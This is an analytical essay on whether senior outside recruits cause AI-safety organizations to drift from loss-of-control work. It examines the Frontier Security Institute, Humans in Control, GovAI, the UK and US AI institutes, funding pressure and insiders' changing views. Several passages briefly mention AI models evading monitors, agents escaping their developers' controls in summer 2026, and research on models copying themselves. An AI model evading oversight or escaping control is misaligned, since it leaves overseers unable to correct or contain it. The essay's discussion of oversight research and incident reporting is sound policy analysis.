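| A choice that would test priorities | Whether to delay military use of AI until testing improves | Whether to praise a candidate who offers only child-safety rules | Whether regulators should learn that a model has escaped |

### The Frontier Security Institute

On 2 June 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from advanced AI, founded the Frontier Security Institute in Washington. The institute's executive director, Isaac "Ike" Harris, closely resembles the former defense officials whom founders worry about hiring. According to the center's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026), Harris served 23 years in the navy, commanded a destroyer and advised the secretary of defense on China and technology security.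 He then worked for the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party and for a supply-chain company. The institute's chief operating officer is a former acting secretary of commerce, and its research director came from RAND.

The parent organization's mission is to ensure that people develop AI safely and in line with human values. The institute aims to close a "capability gap" between frontier AI and the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, Congress and allied institutions. Harris warned that these bodies risk "falling behind" as AI companies advance quickly. A founder who fears loss of control might worry about the opposite, that the military will adopt AI before anyone knows how to control it.

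Dan Hendrycks, the parent's executive director, argued that the institute extends the center's mission. In his view, frontier AI is now a national security technology, and officials need partners who understand both fields. This is a reasonable case for gaining access. If the Pentagon will use these systems anyway, it should hear from people who know how they fail. But Hendrycks did not explain in the announcement how the center would make sure that the institute brings up loss of control with officials once it has access.

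Hendrycks announced the institute and presented Harris's career as a qualification, so the institute's focus on national security is a choice by its parent's leaders rather than mission drift. That focus could still surprise donors who gave to the center because they feared losing control of AI.

The institute described its relationship with the parent more fully in a May 2026 preview of its website, which it may have revised before the launch. *Built for the decisions that actually get made* called AI safety "the larger mission", which the institute would extend to the places where officials make national security decisions. But *Frequently asked questions* listed philanthropies focused on AI risk and American strategic advantage among the institute's audiences, and said the two organizations had "distinct mandates". *Leadership built for this mission* said the center pays for the institute's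 work, but the institute has its own leadership and editorial standards. That independence may help the institute win the Pentagon's trust. It also means that the center's main remedy, if it came to dislike the institute's advice, would be to stop funding it.

Frontier Security Institute's *Four programs. One shared workflow* described the institute's plans. One program would collect findings that AI companies cannot legally share with one another, remove the companies' names and pass the results to the government. Another would develop tests of AI models for the Pentagon with Scale AI, which supplies AI data and software. A third would study how AI affects deterrence between nuclear powers. The fourth would be a week-long course for federal policymakers with George Mason University.

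The first program could do a lot to advance the founders' aims. The Frontier Security Institute argued in *Frontier AI Meets National Security* that companies cannot speak publicly about the national security threats they find in their own systems. A company that caught a model evading its monitors could use the institute to warn officials without embarrassing itself. Whether the program would reduce the risk of losing control of AI depends on whether the institute asks companies for such findings or only for evidence about foreign hackers and weapons.

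The testing program also addresses a problem that safety researchers face. In an interview with ChinaTalk soon after the launch, Harris discussed how to evaluate a model for decisions that nobody can repeat ten times, such as negotiations with Iran. Suppose a model makes a disastrous mistake in 1% of such decisions. Ten trial runs would miss the problem about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰), and a hundred would still miss it about 37% of the time. Rare failures are just as hard to detect when researchers test whether a model occasionally evades oversight, so better methods for one problem could help with the other.

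Most of the interview's other listed topics were about competition, including two bills on export controls, China's advantages in military robots, and how attitudes to risk and the laws of war affect who wins the "deployment race". Loss of control is not on the list, though Harris may have mentioned it in passing. Frontier Security Institute's *For National Security Leaders* claims that adopting AI and keeping America's strategic advantage reinforce each other. That may be true, but a safety nonprofit's founders would first want to know whether adopting AI quickly is compatible with keeping it under control.

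The Frontier Security Institute's choice of people is stronger evidence than its website. By July it had named 14 fellows to advise on its studies, wargames and briefings. Four had worked on strategic competition, China or export controls, including two former CIA analysts. None of the fellows' short biographies mentions AI safety research. JC Herz's comes closest, as she has tested AI and autonomous systems for the Pentagon for more than 20 years. Harris said that frontier AI gives national security "an extraordinary advantage" and that the fellows could help the government seize it.

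The institute was new, so it had no earlier staff for the fellows to outnumber. They would affect the parent center's priorities only if the center began taking direction from the institute or moved money to it from other research.

Little of the institute's output is public, so it is hard to judge. In May its research page described all its publications as forthcoming. On 2 December the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Newsroom* still listed nothing about the institute after its launch. Harris and the fellows may have done more in private briefings, which are a large part of what the institute offers. *Isaac A. Harris*, his biography at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank where he is also an adjunct fellow, describes the institute's focus as policy for deploying AI to American national security operators. It doesn't mention reducing risk, but it devotes only one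 sentence to the institute's focus.

Meanwhile, the parent organization has moved in other directions. Since June it has published a dashboard of wages lost to AI, recruited musicians and Hollywood figures to campaign on AI risk, and released research on AI wellbeing and political bias. It also publicized a coalition's challenge to Anthropic's safety branding ahead of the company's public offering. The dashboard concerns a present harm, and none of these projects suggests that a China specialist has taken over the organization.

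Devin Kim has far more power than Harris over the parent center's agenda, because he leads its research mission and organizational strategy. The center appointed him president on the day it founded the institute. He came from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, where he worked on the tools used to train its Grok models. Kim said that realizing AI's benefits depends on "getting safety right", but almost any new president of the center would say that.

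The November 2026 safety framework proposes a rule on independent testing of high-risk military AI. If the institute supported such a rule even when it delayed a system the Pentagon wanted, that would be good evidence that safety is its larger mission. The institute doesn't appear to have taken a public position on the rule.

### Humans in Control

Humans in Control is trying to make AI safeguards a significant issue in the 2028 presidential election. Vael Gates founded it in January 2026, and Jon Warnow succeeded Gates as executive director on 10 August. Warnow is a climate organizer who co-founded 350.org, had a part in the People's Climate March, and has worked for congressional and presidential candidates. In the announcement, which EA Forum's *Advocacy* lists under both their names, Gates and Warnow wrote that the group needs someone to build a grassroots organization over several years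 and that Warnow has much more experience of this. They also wrote that the group's mission and core strategy "have not changed".

There are some reasons to believe them. Warnow approached the group after becoming concerned about advanced AI, and worked closely with Gates and the team before taking over. Gates could therefore see how Warnow handled decisions, which is better evidence than an interview. Gates also planned to keep supporting the group while looking for another role. But a founder who has just handed over an organization has a strong incentive to present the handover as a success.

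The group's goals are specific enough for outsiders to notice if a director drops them. It wants the winner of the election to take meaningful executive action on AI safeguards by early 2029. In the longer term, it wants a verifiable international agreement that bars companies and countries from developing superintelligent AI without strong scientific evidence that people can control it. That agreement would directly address loss of control, and a director would struggle to present a campaign for faster American AI development as a way to achieve it.

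Humans in Control talks publicly about jobs, data centers, child safety, scams and surveillance, as well as loss of control and other catastrophic risks. The group chose this approach months before Warnow, a climate organizer, became director, so the dates don't support the idea that Warnow widened the campaign to attract more people. In March, it was already asking for donations to protect children and families from unchecked AI, and an April appeal combined shielding children from harmful content with keeping humanity in control of AI's future.

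The August announcement is more explicit about loss of control than those appeals. But Gates and Warnow posted it on LessWrong, an online forum where many readers already worry about the danger, while the appeals were for the general public. The difference in audience could easily explain the difference in message. A fair test of drift would compare messages for the same audience, such as the presentations volunteers give in their towns in 2026 and 2028.

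Volunteers might change the group more than its director does. Gates and Warnow acknowledge that people may care about current harms without wanting to organize around loss of control, and that volunteers could campaign for policies that don't address the group's main concerns. They propose training, community agreements, clear public messages, and teaching that connects present harms to catastrophic ones.

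The group's structure will test these remedies. Paid staff train volunteer leaders, who then recruit and lead teams of their own. Suppose each trainee has an 80% chance of picking up their trainer's emphasis on loss of control. After three rounds of training, only about half of the newest volunteers would share it (0.8³). Many chapters could end up campaigning mainly about data centers even if Warnow remained fully committed to the original mission.

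This would be hard to see in the group's budgets. Manifund's *Student Organizing Program for Humans in Control*, a funding request, includes a $75,000 version of the program that would spend two-thirds of the money on campus chapters, trainings and gatherings, and $7,000 on curriculum, materials and digital tools. Those figures show how the group organizes students but not what it teaches them. A large turnout at "AI Reality Check", a national day of presentations planned for 14 November, would reflect well on Warnow as an organizer, but the slides would be better evidence of priorities.

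Humans in Control also refuses donations from the founders and top executives of frontier AI companies, though it accepts them from other employees. This should make it harder for a company's leaders to soften the campaign, but the rule is based on a donor's job, not on how much of the company they own. An early employee with valuable shares could have nearly as much reason as an executive to oppose an agreement that restricts the company's products. The group is seeking small recurring donations as well as large ones, which could make it less dependent on any single donor.

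The hardest choices will probably come during the 2028 primaries. One candidate might promise strict rules to protect children from chatbots but reject any international limit on superintelligent AI, while a less popular candidate supports the limit. Praising the first candidate would be easier and might attract more volunteers. If the group did that and stopped pressing for the limit, observers could reasonably suspect drift, regardless of the mission stated on its website.

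### Rebecca Hersman at GovAI

Rebecca Hersman has held more senior defense posts than Harris but has much less authority in the organization she joined. She directed the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which counters weapons of mass destruction, and was a deputy assistant secretary of defense. By April 2026, GovAI's *Team* listed her as a senior research scholar. GovAI, a research organization, also has an executive director and a director of research. Hersman has no authority over its direction, so she isn't a senior recruit in the full sense. Her work can show what an experienced official chooses to write about at a safety organization, but it is little evidence of whether such a person would redirect one.

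Hersman's main proposal so far concerns misuse. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026), published on 15 July, calls for an AI threat fusion center where the government and AI companies would exchange classified information. She was responding to the government's order in June that led Anthropic to withdraw two models. Officials and the company had no agreed facts or procedures, so they improvised.

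Through the center, intelligence agencies would tell companies how hostile groups are trying to obtain weapons, so that companies could design better tests and safeguards. Companies, in turn, would report suspicious users, dangerous prompts and outputs, and findings about what their models can do. Staff with security clearances would combine this information, run classified evaluations of models and send warnings in a crisis. Hersman would start with biological weapons and give priority to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, because existing bodies already share information about cyberattacks.

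Hersman never mentions AI systems acting against human intentions. She comes closest when she proposes a channel for companies to report "malign or high-risk behavior". That could include a model's behavior, but the surrounding discussion is about people who misuse models. Developers disclosed their agents' escapes in July and August, so she may have finished the article before she knew about them.

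A small change would let the center handle both dangers. Companies could agree to report any case in which a model got around its controls, even if no hostile user was involved. But the firewalls Hersman wants might then cause trouble. They would stop the government from using shared information to punish companies, so that companies report freely. This makes sense when the threat is a terrorist using a company's model. But when a model has escaped because its developer was careless, a regulator who cannot act on the report may be unable to make the developer improve its controls.

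The article does not prove a priority gap. Hersman's choice of topic partly reflects the job, since the biography at the end of the article lists national security risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, as Hersman's focus at GovAI. Hersman also cites an earlier proposal by the think tank IAPS for a federal "fusion point" for information about AI risk, so the idea of a central place to share such information did not depend on hiring a former weapons official.

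Hersman's other work brings her closer to the people who worry most about losing control of AI. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) runs a project on AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons. IST's *Meet the Executive Committee Members, Working Group Co-Chairs, and Working Group Experts* (2026) lists Hersman and Malo Bourgon among the eight members of the project's executive committee. Bourgon heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that people may be unable to control very advanced AI.

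The project deals with dangers such as leaders having too little time to decide and operators trusting machines too much. These are failures of human control over weapons that can happen without an AI system pursuing aims of its own. The project's final recommendations, due in late 2026, could show whether nuclear experts and AI safety specialists can agree on concrete limits. But outsiders will struggle to tell which ideas were Hersman's, because the committee has eight members and its working groups include many more people.

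## When priorities shift, are recruits the cause?

An organization's priorities can change after a senior hire for reasons unrelated to the hire. A minister decided to rename Britain's AI Safety Institute and reorder its priorities. Nonprofits may talk less about loss of control because they lack money, and people who once put catastrophic risk first may change their minds or take jobs at AI companies. Any of these changes can look just like the work of a recruit with different priorities when seen on a website or a list of publications.

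### Political direction in Britain

When Rishi Sunak's government launched the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, it promised to explore risks ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely, which it called extreme but very unlikely. In February 2025, a government of a different party renamed it the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, explained the change in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee.

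Kyle put misuse first. He listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of the institute's focus, and he had created a team on criminal misuse to work with the Home Office. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which he left to other programs in his department. He addressed loss of control near the end of the letter, citing an international report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. He wrote that risks might also come "from the models themselves" and that the country must not ignore them.

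Founders who feared loss of control over AI had reason to worry about that letter, because ministers often mention near the end what they don't plan to fund. But the work survived, and by June 2026 three of the seven examples the AI Security Institute gave of its research areas dealt directly with loss of control. One was alignment. Another, which the institute calls "control", covers how people can oversee somewhat misaligned systems. The third, autonomy, includes whether models can copy themselves or evade attempts to control them. The institute also backs the Alignment Project, an international funding program that AlgorithmWatch cites as an example of money going to superintelligence.

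The institute's interim director at that time, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, a British intelligence agency. Kyle's letter shows that the instructions to emphasize security came from a minister, but someone who knew only Beaumont's background and the institute's new name might have blamed him. Beaumont worked alongside a chief technology officer and a chief scientist, both from leading AI companies. By the end of November 2026 the institute had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). De Zoete had advised Sunak on AI when the government founded the institute.

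Loss of control became more prominent after the incidents of summer 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) lists it among the dangers ministers may address by strengthening a cybersecurity bill. The institute and the National Cyber Security Centre are working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, and the government wants a way to identify and report near misses.

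The institute's budget was £66 million a year in June 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government promised it another £120 million that October, but does not give the period the money covers. If it were spread over three years, the annual budget would rise to £106 million. The institute's public description of its work does not divide the budget by research area, so the following shares are invented. If loss of control had received a third of the old budget and a quarter of the new one, spending on it would still have risen from £22 million to £26.5 million. Work on loss of control has therefore probably grown since 2023, but it may have become a smaller part of the whole.

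Bias is clearly no longer one of the institute's priorities, although the institute still studies how AI could influence people's views. That change would trouble people who put present harms first much more than it would trouble the founders of a safety nonprofit.

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, objected to the renaming for a different reason. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, pointed to the AI Security Institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and warned that superficial testing "under the banner of security" could approve AI for military use before it was ready. She also wanted evaluators kept out of partnerships with industry. The AI Security Institute has since moved closer to industry, and in October 2026 its home page featured an expanded partnership with Google DeepMind, along with studies of cyberattacks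 and persuasion. The institute relies on close relations with companies to test models before release, so following her advice would probably mean losing some of that access.

None of this is mission drift in the strict sense, because the government created the institute and chose its new priorities. A researcher who joined in 2023 to work on bias might reasonably feel betrayed, but the change came from an election and a minister, not from a colleague hired from the intelligence services.

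### Political direction in the United States

The American counterpart also lost the word "safety" in June 2025, when Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Commerce Department said the new center would concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The center has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

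ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation, found that the center had no permanent leader that November. The government had hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his successor had resigned a few months later. The head of the center's parent institute was filling in. The center received $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. It had stopped publishing its findings on how safely AI systems performed, and by August members of Congress were asking why.

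Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the center's leaders to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior officials would move there and answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics fear the White House could alter or mute findings that embarrass AI companies, while others think being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money.

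These changes are hard to blame on a senior recruit, since nobody has held the director's job for long in 2026. Having someone committed to the original aims did not prevent them either. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had left Anthropic's trust for the institute about a year before Lutnick renamed it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the White House had always had formal authority over the center and was now using it.

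It is unknown whether the center's work on loss of control has shrunk. A count of publications, one of the four signs of drift, would show a collapse, but researchers might be doing the same work in secret. An institute's name is also weak evidence of what it researches. Both governments removed "safety" from their institutes' names within four months of each other, but only the British institute still publicly describes research on loss of control.

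Politics can affect nonprofits too, even though ministers can't rename them. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) describes a White House memo accusing effective altruists of preferring to save "shrimp over families". It also quotes David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, who sees groups tied to the movement as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". A nonprofit facing such attacks might stop using the phrase "loss of control", start talking about national security and look for a retired officer to lead its policy work. The board would have chosen both the new language and the officer in response to the attacks, but an outsider could easily conclude that the officer caused the change in language.

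### Dependence on money

*the soul of ea is in trouble*, a post on an effective altruism forum, describes people who once called themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. They are building organizations and political alliances too large for a niche philosophy or moralizing language. The post says that going too far in this direction is dangerous, and the discussion that followed turned to whether money was pushing them that way.

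One participant thought that most nonprofit leaders feel insecure about funding even when their organization isn't at risk of closing, because they worry about having to dismiss a few employees or missing the chance to expand. Some deliberately adjust their message, but the participant thought that people also come to believe what suits their funding without intending to, that boards choose leaders who seem to fit it, and that staff with other goals get frustrated and leave. If so, the choice of a new director may result from financial pressure that was already changing the organization.

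The reply was that these organizations would lose little by being candid. A project that was 20% or 30% more explicit about the risks it cares about would have less freedom with its funders but would not lose all its money. On this view, Open Philanthropy and the groups it funded still agreed that preventing catastrophe was the ultimate aim, but both sides had come to see talking plainly about it as embarrassing and counterproductive. Each side took the other's silence as confirmation that silence was expected.

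The two positions are compatible. A nonprofit might receive $1.5 million from a safety funder that will renew the grant whatever the nonprofit says in public, and hope for another $500,000 from a general foundation. If speaking plainly about loss of control cuts the chance of the second grant from 80% to 50%, the nonprofit's expected income falls from $1.9 million to $1.75 million, about 8%. It would survive, as predicted in the reply. But $150,000 could be somebody's salary, and the loss will matter to a director who has to lay that person off.

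The participant who described this insecurity also suggested that the problem can arise because safety funders have too little power, not too much. Groups that don't trust those funders to keep supporting them look for money elsewhere, often from donors who care less about extreme risks. A long grant from a committed funder might therefore do more to keep a nonprofit working on the risk of losing control of AI than carefully interviewing its next director.

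Nobody in the exchange offered figures, but the argument can be tested. If an organization has softened its message to attract donors, its private grant applications to safety funders should still discuss loss of control, and it should speak more frankly in public once it has several years of funding. Neither would be likely if a director had persuaded the staff that misuse mattered more.

### Changes among committed insiders

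Some critics think that people who began with the right priorities are the greater danger. On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic went public, Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruism had grown too close to AI companies and too open to handing the future over to AI, and that humanists should take the lead instead. In September, Hendrycks (2026) had warned in *Suicidal Compassion* that utilitarians at AI companies, who judge actions by the total well-being they produce, might risk human extinction for the sake of a universe full of blissful AIs. Hendrycks evidently does not regard outsiders as the main threat, since the Center for AI Safety, which he runs, chose a navy veteran to lead its new institute.

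Open Philanthropy has personal ties to AI companies. Holden Karnofsky, who once represented it on OpenAI's board, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Joe Carlsmith describes a similar move. He had led the team that examined the beliefs behind Open Philanthropy's priorities, including how soon powerful AI might arrive and how bad it might be, and he left to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. Someone who makes that move may fear loss of control just as much as before. But a funder whose staff often go on to work at a company, or hope to, may find it harder to campaign against that company.

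The people criticized have given several answers, though not to Williams directly. Zachary Robinson, who now heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told Agence France-Presse ten days earlier that it would be false to equate the movement with AI safety, and that global health had received much more of its money for many years. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the movement cares only about AI, but it doesn't show that the part working on AI is independent of the companies. eNCA quotes others at a movement conference who stressed that the movement has no leader and that members interpret its values differently, which makes it hard to say that the movement as a whole has drifted.

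Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the biggest funder of AI safety nonprofits, was an early investor in Anthropic. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026) reproduces a *New York Times* report in which he said that he and his wife, Cari Tuna, had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and everyone else at the frontier should slow down. In early 2025 the couple moved their shares, which would now be worth billions of dollars, to a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally. This is good evidence that greed does not explain his views. Some conflict of interest remains, because the nonprofit, which the couple's spokesman declined to name, will have more to give away if Anthropic's share price rises.

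Anthropic says it has tried to make companies compete on safety and remains true to its founding vision. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) contrasts this with the views of former allies. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. On the day of the public offering, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters to demand a ban on AI systems that build more powerful AI on their own. They included Jacob Coxon, who had resigned as an Anthropic researcher in September over safety. These examples suggest that people in AI safety can oppose Anthropic, but it remains unclear whether the people with the most money and influence in effective altruism will.

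Former employees also told Nolan that Anthropic had struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew to more than 5,000 people. Ordinary hiring could have caused this even without senior recruits, because a company growing that fast cannot fill every post from the small community that founded it.

Whether Anthropic's founders have drifted depends partly on how hard one thinks it is to make AI safe. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company looks great to those who think the problems are difficult but within reach of its methods, while those who think the problems go well beyond those methods see a grim outlook for everyone. Two people who give the same weight to loss of control can disagree completely about whether joining Anthropic serves the cause. An employer who asked only how worried they were would miss this disagreement.

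Insiders also change priorities openly and give their reasons. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, which began as a memo for a meeting of the movement's leaders, argues for expanding well beyond traditional AI safety. The causes it would add include the welfare of AI systems, the character developers give them, AI persuasion, and the concentration of power. A nonprofit whose founders took this advice could move much of its work away from loss of control without hiring any outsiders.

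OpenAI changed course under some of its founders, and CSET published mostly on competition and talent under the director its funder trusted most. Such cases count against treating commitment to the cause as a sufficient safeguard. They do not show that outsiders are safer, because nobody knows what outsiders would have done in the same positions.

### A comparison that could separate the causes

The four explanations predict different things, at least when only one of them is at work.

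| Cause | When the change begins | Which organizations change | What might reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior recruit | After the appointment | Those that made such an appointment | Replacing the recruit and the people they hired |
| Political direction | After an election, an order or a public attack | Those exposed to the same government | A different government |
| Dependence on money | Before a renewal or fundraising drive | Those seeking the same donors | Secure funding for several years |
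| Insiders' changing views | After new evidence, arguments or ties to companies | Those whose leaders share a social circle | New evidence, or leaders with fewer ties |

To isolate the effect of recruits, a researcher would compare similar organizations that face the same politics and depend on the same funders, some with senior outside recruits and some without. Suppose both groups devoted 60% of their spending to loss of control in 2026, and by 2029 the share had fallen to 40% among those with senior outside recruits and 45% among the rest. The recruits would then account for at most about five points of the first group's 20-point drop, because the share fell 15 points in the group without them.

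The comparison works only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without the appointments. A board that has already decided to work on national security is more likely to hire a former defense official, who would get the blame for a decision made before they arrived. The researcher should therefore check whether the groups were moving in the same direction for several years before the appointments. Board minutes would also help, if organizations were willing to share them.

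A better comparison would use close decisions, in which a board struggled to choose between two finalists much like the former defense official and the thirty-year-old. Organizations that narrowly picked the outsider should resemble those that narrowly picked the insider in most other ways, including their politics and their need for money. Cases in which an outsider accepted the job and then withdrew for family reasons would also be useful, because the board wanted the same kind of leader but did not get one.

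The main obstacle is the small number of organizations. Changes in spending shares vary between organizations for many reasons, with a standard deviation of perhaps 15 percentage points. With ten organizations in each group, the difference between the group averages would have a standard error of 6.7 points (15 × √(2/10)), which is larger than the five-point effect in the example. Reducing the standard error to 2.5 points, half the size of the effect, would take 72 organizations in each group, and probably fewer nonprofits than that in the field have appointed senior outsiders. A comparison of ten pairs could detect a large effect, such as recruits cutting work on loss of control by half, but it would miss the gradual drift that people in the field worry about most.

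An average could also hide recruits who shift priorities in opposite directions. At RAND, critics complained that a new leader was adding catastrophic risk to the agenda. A study that averaged his effect with that of a recruit who removed it from another organization's agenda might find no effect. To tell the two apart, the study would need a record of each recruit's priorities before they started, which few employers keep.

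A large funder is in the best position to test whether recruits cause the shift. Coefficient Giving can ask many grantees for budgets, plans and the names of finalists for senior jobs. It could then have someone who doesn't know which grantees hired outsiders classify their spending. It would also have to ask for the same details from organizations it does not fund, because its own grantees have a reason to label their work as whatever they think the funder wants.
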